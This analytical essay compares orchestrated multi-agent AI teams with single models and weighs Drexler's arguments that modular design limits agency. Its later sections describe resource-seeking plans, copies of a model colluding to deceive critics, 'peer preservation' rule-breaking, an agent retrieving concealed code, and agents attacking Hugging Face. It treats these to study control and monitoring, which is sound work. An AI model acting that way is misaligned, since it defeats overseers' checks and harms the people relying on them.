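Models that are similarly weak on their own can gain very different amounts from orchestration. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash started with similar accuracy, 21% and 25%, but orchestration added 35 points to GPT-5.5's score and less than one to Gemini's. Working alone, GPT-5.5 used no tools on 54% of the questions, whereas under orchestration the planner repeatedly prompted it for evidence. Sourati and colleagues then gave a single GPT-5.5 agent as many calls as the orchestrated version, and separately forced it to act before answering.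 Neither change closed more than 37% of the gap, because the agent ran one action and then repeated its original answer. If that share held across all the questions, extra compute could explain at most about 13 of the 35 points, and the other 22 or so would come from how the system organised the work.

The same arrangement worsened the performance of the strongest models. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra needed four calls to correctly answer whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. In the orchestrated version, its verifier rejected a table headed "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that the answer could not be determined. More often the verifier was too lenient, and it approved 87% of the strong models' wrong answers. Cemri and colleagues similarly found that reviewing agents in older systems made superficial checks.

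Orchestration also reduced accuracy on underspecified questions. A single agent tended to state its assumptions, but orchestrated agents stopped doing so. Once the planner has turned a vague question into precise subtasks, the agents that carry them out may not be able to tell that the original question was vague.

A score for good procedure can hide a decline in answer quality. Under orchestration, the strong models took 11 percentage points more of the expected benchmark steps, but their answers got worse.

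### How much specialists contribute

None of these comparisons tests a team of separately trained specialists against a team of copies of one model with the same compute, so the gain from specialisation is the least certain part of any lead. Nvidia's Orchestrator-8B narrowly beat GPT-5 on very hard questions, but it could call GPT-5 as well as specialist models for mathematics and programming.

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divided diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing among possible conditions. It tested several general models on each job and combined the best model for each into a "Best of Breed" team. Teams generally did better than single agents in this study, but the Best of Breed team reached the right diagnosis only 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for one of the leading teams not selected this way. Testing each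 part alone doesn't measure how well its output suits the next part, so a builder who picks solvers by their individual scores may miss what matters most when they are combined.

Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 teams that did research on the web. Under an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only of the strong model. In one exception, a weak Claude model directing strong ones scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team made only of the strong model. Across all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. Debating teams gained 2 points from mixing, largely because of the stronger member. The models differed in general ability, not specialty, so the experiment is limited evidence about Drexler's narrow solvers, but it suggests that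 a strong orchestrator can't make up for weak workers.

*ORCH* combined models from different developers and tested the system with and without one of them. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the full system scored 73.3%, compared with 56.0% for the best single model. Without its third model, the system still scored 70.0%. Repeated analysis followed by a merge therefore seems to have mattered more than having that particular model, though part of the benefit may come from extra compute, for the reason given above.

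### What parallel work adds

Agents that work at the same time can finish sooner even if they are no more accurate. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University says in IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough* that *N* agents can be *N* times as fast as one, provided the task splits into simultaneous streams. Few tasks split completely. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in order, the best possible speed-up is

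*1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)*

a standard result in computing known as Amdahl's law. With a fifth of the work in that position, eight agents are at most 3.3 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than five times as fast. The formula ignores the time that agents spend coordinating. In Klang and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini took about three times as long under orchestration as alone with five tasks, but only a little over a third as long with eighty.

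When there is a deadline or a limit on the number of rounds, a team's speed can make it more accurate, because it can look in more places before reaching the limit. That probably accounts for some of the gain in financial analysis. But the work of coordinating grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues' data fit a curve in which a team of *n* agents needs about *2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724* turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the curve predicts 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. They argue that, with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning.

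The best team size varies with the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew beyond that. In *OrchBench*'s largest simulations, the number of agents had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.02). The share of intermediate results that reached the agents that needed them correlated much more strongly with quality (0.61 to 0.95).

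### How long a lead lasts

A team built on one model can perform worse than a later model working alone. In Sourati and colleagues' tests, which used the same questions and tools for both, GPT-5.5 averaged about 21% alone and roughly 56% with orchestration. GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, averaged about 70% without orchestration. It also examined the data without instructions from a planner, so it didn't have the fault that orchestration had corrected in GPT-5.5.

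On two public benchmarks in 2026, one system's score was followed within months by a higher score from another. On 3 February a system by Johan Land led ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with 72.9%, and by 12 February Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. In May, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest mathematics problems. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, but on a corrected set of problems, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

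These scores show that leads can be brief, but they are weak evidence that single models overtake composed systems. Deep Think and Astra would count as single models only if neither relied on multiple calls, models or rounds of checking, and the scores don't show whether they did. Nine days is also too short for Google to have built Deep Think in response to Land's result, so the first change of lead depended a good deal on when the systems were released.

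A product's name doesn't show whether it is a single model. A program that uses vLLM's router sends its request to what looks like one model, called "vllm-sr/auto", and gets back one ordinary answer, though several models may have worked on it. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a product called Fugu that works on the same principle. If such a product topped a benchmark under its own name, readers could easily mistake the combined result of several models for the result of one.

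Builders can also put the newer model into the old structure. This worked in programming contests, where a hand-designed search around stronger models regained the lead that o3 had taken without one. It does not always work, because the planner and verifier that helped GPT-5.5 made the strongest models in Sourati and colleagues' test less accurate. A structure that compensates for one model's faults may need to be redesigned or removed for the next model.

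## Whether combined specialists add up to general intelligence

A team of models can beat any individual model at financial analysis and still be useless at almost everything else. Drexler's capability claim was that a system with enough solvers, suitably connected, should handle nearly any task people want done. Whether such a system would have general intelligence depends on what its parts can do together and on what the term means, which is disputed.

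### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which reaches it alone. Each agent would have skills or tools that others lack, and would pass tasks to agents that could do them better. *Holos* (2026), which presents a design for a very large network of agents, similarly treats AGI as a property that a whole population of limited agents might have.

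Such a network will form only if delegation is cheap. A business has little reason to pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough, but it has to find the specialist, connect to it and check the result. Shared protocols lower the cost of doing this. The Model Context Protocol standardises how models reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent standardises messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if the cost falls to almost nothing, it could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

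A network of specialised agents could become general slowly, as it accumulated skills until few gaps remained, or suddenly, when a better orchestrator made use of skills that were already there. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lacked. The network could also include people. If it hired a chemist to run one experiment but set its own objectives, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

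Some of this already exists, and some is conjecture:

| Part of the hypothesis | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents with complementary skills | Observed, although many teams run on a single model |
| Shared protocols | Observed |
| Cheap delegation | Partly observed: routing between models cuts costs, often with some loss of accuracy |
| A jump in ability from a better orchestrator | Observed only on a small scale: Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 by two points on one test |
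| Slow accumulation until the network is general | Conjecture |
| General intelligence without an orchestrator | Conjecture |

Tomašev and colleagues state that they are writing about future networks. They also wrote when single models were weaker. They cited a time horizon of under three hours for most models' programming work, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, though METR does not consider that figure robust. The difference matters because the hypothesis is about whether a network or a single model reaches general intelligence first. Better models improve a network, but they also bring a single generally intelligent model closer.

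A patchwork AGI would have no launch date, so people might not notice its arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They would also track how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that interact heavily. To test whether a member can solve a task alone, they would have to give it all the team's tools.

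### What a mixed team gains

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) modelled what a team can do that its members cannot. Their economic model describes firms that employ people, AI agents or both. They separate competence at particular skills from coordination, meaning how well an agent works with others. They stress that the results are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts.

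Their example has two skills, coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A team's competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its average scores *c* and *w*:

*L = 2 / (1/c + 1/w)*

This kind of average stays low if either score is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5.

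Output per worker also depends on the number of workers *m* and their average coordination *k*:

*output per worker = L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)*

The middle term is the benefit of dividing work more finely, which levels off as the team grows. The last term shrinks with size whenever *k* is below 1, because each worker has more colleagues to keep track of. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is a little ad hoc. They give coders and writers a *k* of 0.75, which makes six the best size for a team:

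| Team | Competence | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 13.8 |

Most of the gain comes from mixing skills. Going from one coder to six raises output per worker by less than 40%, while replacing half the coders with writers nearly triples it. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence.

A worker who is bad at both coding and writing can still be worth hiring. The two coordinators in the example score 1 at coding, 1 at writing and 0.97 at coordination. Alone, each would produce about 2.3, so testing the workers individually would rank the coordinators last. But adding one to each of two mixed teams raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, a gain of more than 8 per coordinator.

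The threshold for increasing returns is *k* = 1. Output per worker falls once a team grows past its best size if *k* is below 1, but keeps rising however large the team becomes if *k* is above 1. If a company expanded a team of AI agents from 100 to 10,000, output per agent would fall by about 15% with *k* at 0.96 and rise by about 22% with *k* at 1.04. Imas and colleagues think AI agents might cross the threshold because copies of one model can share their complete working records and pursue the same objective, but they consider whether this will happen an empirical question.

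Copies of one model cannot form a mosaic, however. A thousand agents that each score 9 at coding and 1 at writing still average 9 and 1, so they can work in parallel but all have the same gaps. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that a network's members may be copies, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But in the mosaic model, copies add nothing to one another's skills.

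A mixed team's average on any skill cannot exceed its best member's score. Suppose the product must also meet a safety standard that nobody on the team understands, so everyone scores 0.1 on a third skill. Extending the same harmonic mean to three skills gives 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/0.1) = 0.29. A mosaic can fill a gap only if some member has the missing skill, and the model does not allow the team to learn it.

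### Whether agents learn to work together

Imas and colleagues believe that current AI agents are well below the coordination threshold. Part of their evidence is the failure rates from Cemri and colleagues and the 17-fold amplification of errors from Kim and colleagues. Neither is a good measure of how much harm poor coordination does.

They also report that agents trained together readily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour, citing an interview that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave to the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. A likely reason is that cooperation helps only when several agents do it. For example, an agent gains nothing by sending useful messages until the others have learned to use them.

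OpenAI seems to have partly overcome this. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. In September it announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. But Imas and colleagues report that Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination, and the rest to how well a single agent can work on a long task. That is one insider's rough estimate, but he leads OpenAI's public explanations of its multi-agent work and has little obvious reason to understate its importance.

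The two sources interpret another event in opposite ways. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI describes how the agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to, while Imas and colleagues list the attack as a breakdown of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be right, but the model cannot represent agents that cooperate well on something their operators never wanted, because it uses one number for the cost of communication, shared norms and conflicting aims.

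### An archipelago of experts

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reject the patchwork hypothesis that a system with enough skills is generally intelligent. A calculator contains efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one into a new method. They would call a huge collection of such abilities capable but not intelligent, because they think intelligence means explaining more and more with a few ideas. Their main example is the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Physicists use it for gravity, electric forces and sound.

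The objection was made about single language models, but it also applies to composed systems, whose parts may have no ideas in common. Test scores cannot show whether a system uses compressed ideas, so researchers have to look inside it. One possible example of such ideas came from a network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board. Later work suggested that this might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

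Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human thinking would fail this test too. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Some participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. In one version, only 3 of 15 participants who had read the story found the answer. When the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, 76% found at least part of the answer in one experiment, and everyone solved the problem in another.

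Experts are also narrower than they appear. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly on heart cases and expert bridge players adapted less easily than novices to arbitrary rule changes. He thinks experts usually seem flexible because they have already met so many variations. He argues that if people count this as intelligence, they should also count an "archipelago" of millions of isolated specialist modules as general intelligence.

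Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a real case of one idea working across fields. He suggests, though, that scientists who repeatedly find such ideas may just be the luckiest of the many who try. He notes that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to be any one in the sequence of papers they publish. But some scientists could still be consistently better than others, even if the timing of each one's best work is random.

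He gives good evidence that expertise is narrow, but this does not establish that general intelligence is a collection of expertise. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology could have trained as a cardiologist instead. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, follows Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and François Chollet in defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire skills in any field, not the skills a system already has. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about children, who know much less than adults but, on this view, have the same general intelligence. An archipelago could meet this standard if it included something like Drexler's solver-building layer and could build a new solver without enormous amounts of data.

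The tumour experiments also suggest how a system composed of specialists might fail. Most people could use the story once someone pointed it out, but few noticed for themselves that it was relevant. In a composed system, the router or orchestrator has to identify which skills are relevant to a problem. If it doesn't, the system could fail to solve the problem even though it contains every skill required.

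### Tasks that nobody foresaw

The ability to handle new tasks matters much more under some definitions of general intelligence than others. Tomašev and colleagues' definition covers tasks that humans routinely perform, and developers could list most of those in advance. A large enough collection of specialists might therefore qualify without handling anything new. If general intelligence is instead the capacity to acquire skills, the main test is how the system handles new tasks.

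Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument that composed systems are the better route to AGI. They assume that the world's work consists of *K* separate tasks. Describing an input takes *D* numbers, but the inputs for any one task vary in at most *d* ways, where *d* is much smaller than *D*. With *N* training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are roughly

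*single model: N^(−1/D)*

*router and specialists: K × N^(−1/d)*

If there are ten tasks, *D* is 20 and *d* is 5, the single model has the lower error up to about 4.6 million examples. With a billion examples, the specialists' error is less than half the single model's.

The comparison favours the specialists from the start because they are given the simpler structure within the 20-dimensional space, while the single model is treated as unable to detect it and has to learn the whole space. Some single models divide their work internally, such as the translation network with thousands of small experts that Drexler described. Liao and colleagues accept that these networks benefit from the same principle. Their argument therefore supports dividing labour, but gives weaker support for dividing it between separate agents.

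It also doesn't show that the system could handle unforeseen tasks, because the list of *K* tasks is fixed and the main result assumes a nearly perfect router. Liao and colleagues analyse routing mistakes separately. In that analysis, different tasks depend on unrelated features of the input, so a specialist that receives the wrong task gets almost none of the information it needs. If a new task differs from the old ones in the same way, none of the existing specialists will suit it. With a neural network as the router, their bound on the rate of routing mistakes also grows with the square root of *K*. Four times as many specialists therefore double the bound unless the router gets more training examples, so Kilov's millions of modules would need a very good router.

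Computing provides a better argument that a system made of narrow parts can, in principle, handle new tasks. A processor performs only simple operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, and every program is a combination of them. Similarly, 100 solvers can form a million different three-step sequences, most of which no designer will have considered. Finding the right sequence is difficult, and for a processor, a programmer usually does it.

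A direct test would keep the set of specialists fixed, use tasks written by outsiders that the system's designers had never seen, and compare the results with those of a single model with the same tools and computing power. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Su and colleagues came closest when they gave Orchestrator-8B unfamiliar solvers, but that is different from giving it an unfamiliar kind of task.

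### Where the generality comes from

Suppose the traveller in Lisbon has bought an antique tile and asks her assistant whether she can take it home. Nobody built the route planner, the calculator or the translator to answer this. If the assistant answers correctly, the orchestrator may have identified that it needed the tile's age and the export rules, and found a way to get both from narrow solvers, or the "translator" may be a general language model that had already learned the rules in training. An experimenter could test these explanations by replacing one part at a time, first swapping the translator for a program that can only translate, then swapping the orchestrator for a fixed script.

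Existing results are less clear-cut than that experiment's would be, but they mostly suggest that a combined system's generality comes from general models among its parts. Orchestrator-8B did much worse when its pool of solvers no longer included GPT-5, although other solvers had changed too. The mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested depended more on strong workers than on a strong orchestrator. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the members are general models, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They leave open how far a group of identical models can go beyond the gains from parallel work.

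The success of today's teams is therefore weak evidence that narrow abilities add up to general ones, because the individual members already had most of the breadth. Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis is compatible with this, since it requires only that each member falls short of AGI, and general models from different developers may have different gaps. Drexler's picture of many small tiles has less support. Even Nvidia's position paper in favour of small specialised models assigns planning and unexpected errors to a large general model, which would probably have to handle unforeseen tasks too.

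## Arguments that modular structure limits agency

Many composed systems get their breadth from general models, which could plan and pursue a goal if asked. The claim that such a system is less of an agent must therefore depend on how its builders divide the work and connect the parts. Drexler gives four main reasons to think these choices matter: the parts' preferences need not add up to one set of preferences, each part works on a task that ends, each knows only the information it receives, and rival parts can expose one another.

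### Preferences that do not add up

The picture of AI risk that Drexler opposed treats a very intelligent system as an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Much of its support comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and meets four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
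- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that has A as a prize to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Any agent that meets all four acts as if it gave each outcome *x* a utility *u(x)* and chose the gamble with the highest value of

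*p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …*

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome.

The theorem does not specify which outcomes the agent values, and Drexler points out that its conditions are easy to satisfy. A system satisfies them if it never acts or if it values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once also satisfies them, because it cannot contradict itself. He also describes many useful solvers as fixed functions, which always turn the same input into the same output. Examples include a translator and a model that predicts whether people would approve of a plan. Such a function can involve any amount of reasoning, but it has nothing to gain or lose from later outcomes, because they do not change its output.

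Even when every part has a utility function, the whole may not have one. Suppose the traveller's assistant in Lisbon has three advisers, which rank the ways to reach the airport by cost, speed and comfort:

| Adviser | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Bus | Metro | Taxi |
| Speed | Metro | Taxi | Bus |
| Comfort | Taxi | Bus | Metro |

If the assistant decides by majority vote among its advisers, it prefers the bus to the metro, the metro to the taxi, and the taxi to the bus. These preferences are not transitive, so no utility function can represent them, even though each adviser's preferences are consistent. Drexler adds that treating all the services as a single agent ignores a client's option to consult one service and then its competitor.

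A builder can easily remove the inconsistency, however, by having each adviser score the options and then choosing the option with the highest weighted total. Training all the parts together on a single measure of success would also push them towards a common objective. And a system can be a capable agent without being consistent, since people regularly violate the four conditions and still carry out plans that last for years.

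Drexler concludes that intelligent services need not "collapse into utility-maximizing AI agents". His argument supports that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out building such an agent out of services. Most of today's teams of agents also fit his premise poorly, because an orchestrator directs all the parts towards one user's request. The premise fits better where agents work for different owners with conflicting interests.

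### Tasks that end

Many AI safety researchers worry about what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for agents whose goals concern the future. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so it has no use for resources that arrive after the sentence is finished.

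The length of the task affects whether training encourages a solver to acquire extra computing power. Suppose spending effort on this lowers the solver's score on the present task by 5 points and raises its score on every later task by 1 point. If developers score the solver on the present task alone, training will discourage the effort. If they score it on the present task and *n* later ones together, the effort gains *n* − 5 points, and training will encourage it whenever *n* is above 5.

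Drexler thinks that nearly all practical work, including choosing services, monitoring their quality and upgrading them, can consist of tasks that end. He accepts that a large collection of services would still tend to gather resources and improve its technology, because people keep and develop useful software. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", a biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light. The world economy has them too, and he thinks it is a mistake to infer from them that the economy has a will.

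A bounded task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by converting every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery.

A more serious difficulty is that the output of a bounded task may not itself be bounded. Imagine a planner that runs for an hour and writes a plan to make a company the market leader within ten years. The planner gains nothing if the plan succeeds. But if developers trained it to write plans that work, its plan may well include acquiring resources and stopping rivals from interfering. Whichever parts of the system carried out the plan would then pursue these dangerous subgoals. Someone can at least read a written plan and reject it, which is harder with a goal hidden inside a neural network. This helps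 only if someone reads the plan and understands what it would lead to.

It is also uncertain whether training on short tasks produces a system with only short-term goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but different behaviour later. They also warn that models trained to continue human writing may imitate human drives such as self-preservation. A model could have such a drive even during a two-second translation job, though it would have few chances to act on it.

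Route planners and translators meet Drexler's premise, but many agents no longer do. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on programming tasks that take people up to a day, which is long enough for early steps to bring benefits later. Drexler himself describes a system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. That objective has no end date, and dividing the system into modules would not give it one.

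### Information that never arrives

The argument from information makes the fewest assumptions about what goes on inside a part. A system's output can depend only on what entered it, either in training or in use. Let *S* be a secret, *R* everything the part has ever received, and *O* its output. The data-processing inequality, which explains why handoffs lose information, also gives

*I(S; R) ≥ I(S; O)*

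so the output cannot reveal more about the secret than the part received. If nothing that reached the translator is related to the traveller's card number, the translator cannot disclose it. Nor can it pass the number to another part, however the two encode their messages. Drexler emphasises that this works even when nobody understands the neural networks involved. A part may infer things that nobody told it, but he thinks there are limits. For example, no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

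He suggests a related way to control abilities. If developers give a part an efficient outside tool during training, training puts little pressure on it to develop the same ability internally, and it will have to call the tool whenever it needs that ability. An operator can then watch the calls. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started calling a service that helps to synthesise neurotoxins, the operator would have good reason to stop it.

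In practice, *I(S; R)* is rarely zero, and small leaks add up. Suppose a part can ask a customer database only yes-or-no questions. Each answer gives it at most one bit of information, but 20 answers are enough to single out one customer among a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A part with tools can also retrieve information it was not given, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the concealed source code in METR's tests. This is consistent with the inequality, since the code did reach the model, but it shows that an information limit fails if the part can get past the boundary that enforces it.

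Current systems meet the premise better for some kinds of information than for others. A builder can fairly reliably keep a password or a medical record from a language model, as long as the model has no way to access it. But a general model already has general knowledge from its training, so a builder cannot withhold that knowledge when giving the model a translation job.

### Rivals that check one another

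Drexler's last argument is that a builder can get trustworthy answers from parts that are not individually trustworthy. Several systems propose answers and others look for faults in them. To deceive the client, the proposer needs every critic that could notice the deception to stay silent, and Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile. He lists five conditions that affect how likely it is. The last column of this table applies them to a team made of copies of one model:

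| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts that must cooperate | Few | Many | Many copies, but all with the same weights |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails | Depends on whether the builder acts on a single objection |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same training, though instructions can differ |
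| Decisions | Repeated and visible to all | Made once and mostly hidden | Depends on memory and shared records |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Present | Absent | Likely, unless the builder gives them different information |

He argues that builders would choose the conditions in the third column for ordinary practical reasons. Varied proposals lead to better answers, critics catch honest mistakes too, and it is natural to give each part only the information its task requires. He also agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions.

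The number of critics helps greatly if they are independent. Suppose each has a 30% chance of exposing a certain deception. With ten critics, the chance that at least one exposes it is

*1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97*

If the ten critics always behave identically, the chance stays at 30%, the same as with one critic. If they behave identically half the time and independently the other half, the chance is about 64%.

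Copies of one model can fail together without colluding, because a critic may have the same blind spots as the proposer. In Sourati and colleagues' tests, the verifier ran on the same model as the agents it checked. This may be why it was so lenient, but they didn't test a verifier that ran on another developer's model.

Copies may also be able to collude without exchanging messages. Two copies with the same information will tend to make the same decision, so each has some reason to expect that if it stays silent, the other will too. Drexler considers a similar worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer one another's existence and decide to cooperate against their operators. He argues that they would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including hostile judges, and would conclude that deception was too risky. This argument is much weaker when every judge is a copy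 of the system it judges. Bengio and colleagues observe that it may be rational for an AI to create other systems that share its goals if it is trying to preserve those goals rather than one running copy of itself. *AI Safety* (2026) also describes "peer preservation", in which models break safety rules to protect other AIs, and suggests that they may be imitating human drives.

Collusion between copies is not inevitable, because a builder can give the critic different instructions, withhold the proposer's working record, and start every critic without a memory, so that no copy can reward another for staying silent. But Imas and colleagues point out that copies work together efficiently partly because they can share complete records and a single objective. A builder who wants an efficient team therefore has a reason to let them share both, although rivalry between copies is weakest under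 those conditions.

Drexler's argument is conceptual, and he cites no experiment on copies. An experiment could give a proposer a chance to gain by deceiving the client, then test whether critics that are copies of the proposer expose the deception as often as critics from other developers who have the same information. If they did, similarity between proposer and critic would matter less than it appears to.

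### Abilities and permissions

A component of a modular system can be limited by its abilities or by what its surroundings let it do. A program that can only translate cannot plan a burglary, whatever it is connected to. A general model working as a translator could plan one, but it may have no money, no memory and no way to contact anyone except its client.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions available to a system, and goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. Limits on ability reduce intelligence, and limits on permissions reduce affordances. Bengio and colleagues think a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways that worry them, so removing any one would prevent most scenarios in which people lose control.

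Limits on a part's abilities remain when someone connects it to something new, but they are hard to verify because a test shows only what the part did during the test. They are also hard to create. Michaud and colleagues found that deleted skills came back after a little retraining. Permissions are much easier to manage. An operator can list the files a part may read and the money it may spend, and can change the list in minutes, but the next operator can loosen these limits just as quickly, perhaps to save time on an urgent job.

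The permissions that restrict what a part can reach offer less protection as models improve, because a part that is good at finding flaws in software may be able to get past them. This is a particular problem for composed systems whose parts are all general models. Their builders have given up most of the limits on ability that Drexler expected from specialised training, so they have to rely largely on permissions.

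### The open agency model

Drexler allowed for general models in a later design, which he set out in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He proposed that AI should carry out large, consequential tasks through "open agencies" in which people can see the separate roles, instead of through a single opaque agent. Suppose a coastal city wants to reduce flooding. An open agency might handle the job like this:

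- Several models propose plans, such as building a sea wall, restoring wetlands or moving a neighbourhood.
- Other models judge the plans by predicting their costs and effects and looking for faults.
- City officials decide which plan to adopt.
- Separate systems and contractors act on the plan, each with a limited job, a budget and a deadline.
- Auditors compare the results with the forecasts, and the officials revise the plan if necessary.

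The design draws on all the arguments except the one about coherence. The proposers and judges are rivals, the jobs end, and a contractor's system need not see the city's other accounts. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that a large model of any ability could fill any or all of them. Dividing the work therefore doesn't limit how capable each part is, so the design's safety can't depend on its parts being ignorant or narrow.

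He also thinks an open agency would be easier to correct. An agent with its own goal may resist attempts to change it, whereas a planning model receives the goal as part of its prompt. If the officials decide that protecting homes matters more than protecting the port, they can write a new prompt and get new plans.

This is a good reason to expect the planner to accept a new goal, but the whole agency could still be hard to redirect. Companies and governments consist of people who take instructions and can be replaced, but they are notoriously slow to change course. By the time the officials change their minds, the city may have signed contracts and built half the wall. How easily an open agency can change its goals therefore depends on details that separating the roles does not settle, such as who can cancel a contract.

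The officials also need a real choice. If one model drafts the plans, judges them and writes the summary that the officials read, it controls most of what they know about the options. Using a model from another developer as the judge would help, as would letting the officials question the judge directly.

Today's orchestrated teams have some of this structure. Sourati and colleagues' teams had separate planners, workers and verifiers, but no person chose between plans along the way. Leaving that choice out is reasonable for questions about a database, but for a flood defence it would remove the human role on which Drexler's design most depends.

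### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose building a powerful AI system without goals. Their 2025 design, Scientist AI, has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system does not choose actions, and an outside program or a person decides what to do with its estimates.

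Both components follow Bayesian probability, in which the weight of a theory *T* after seeing data *D* is

*P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D | T)*

The first factor favours short theories and the second favours theories that fit the data. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose it has to estimate whether a software update will cause an outage. One theory has a weight of 0.7 and puts the risk at 1%, while another has a weight of 0.3 and puts it at 50%. The average is

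*0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157*

or about 16%. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail, a check that blocks an agent's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. They add that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it is checking.

Several features of the design are meant to keep goals out:

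- Developers train the system on a fixed set of data, and it receives no reward for what happens in the world after it answers.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so there is no room to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions.
- The training data record that someone wrote a sentence, not that the sentence is true. The system has to explain why people write about ambition or self-preservation, and is not trained to write like them.

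Bengio and colleagues also argue that the preference for short theories makes hidden agendas less likely. If an agenda adds 10 bits to a theory, the theory's starting weight falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The longer theory could overcome that penalty by fitting the data better, but they expect an agenda to make predictions worse.

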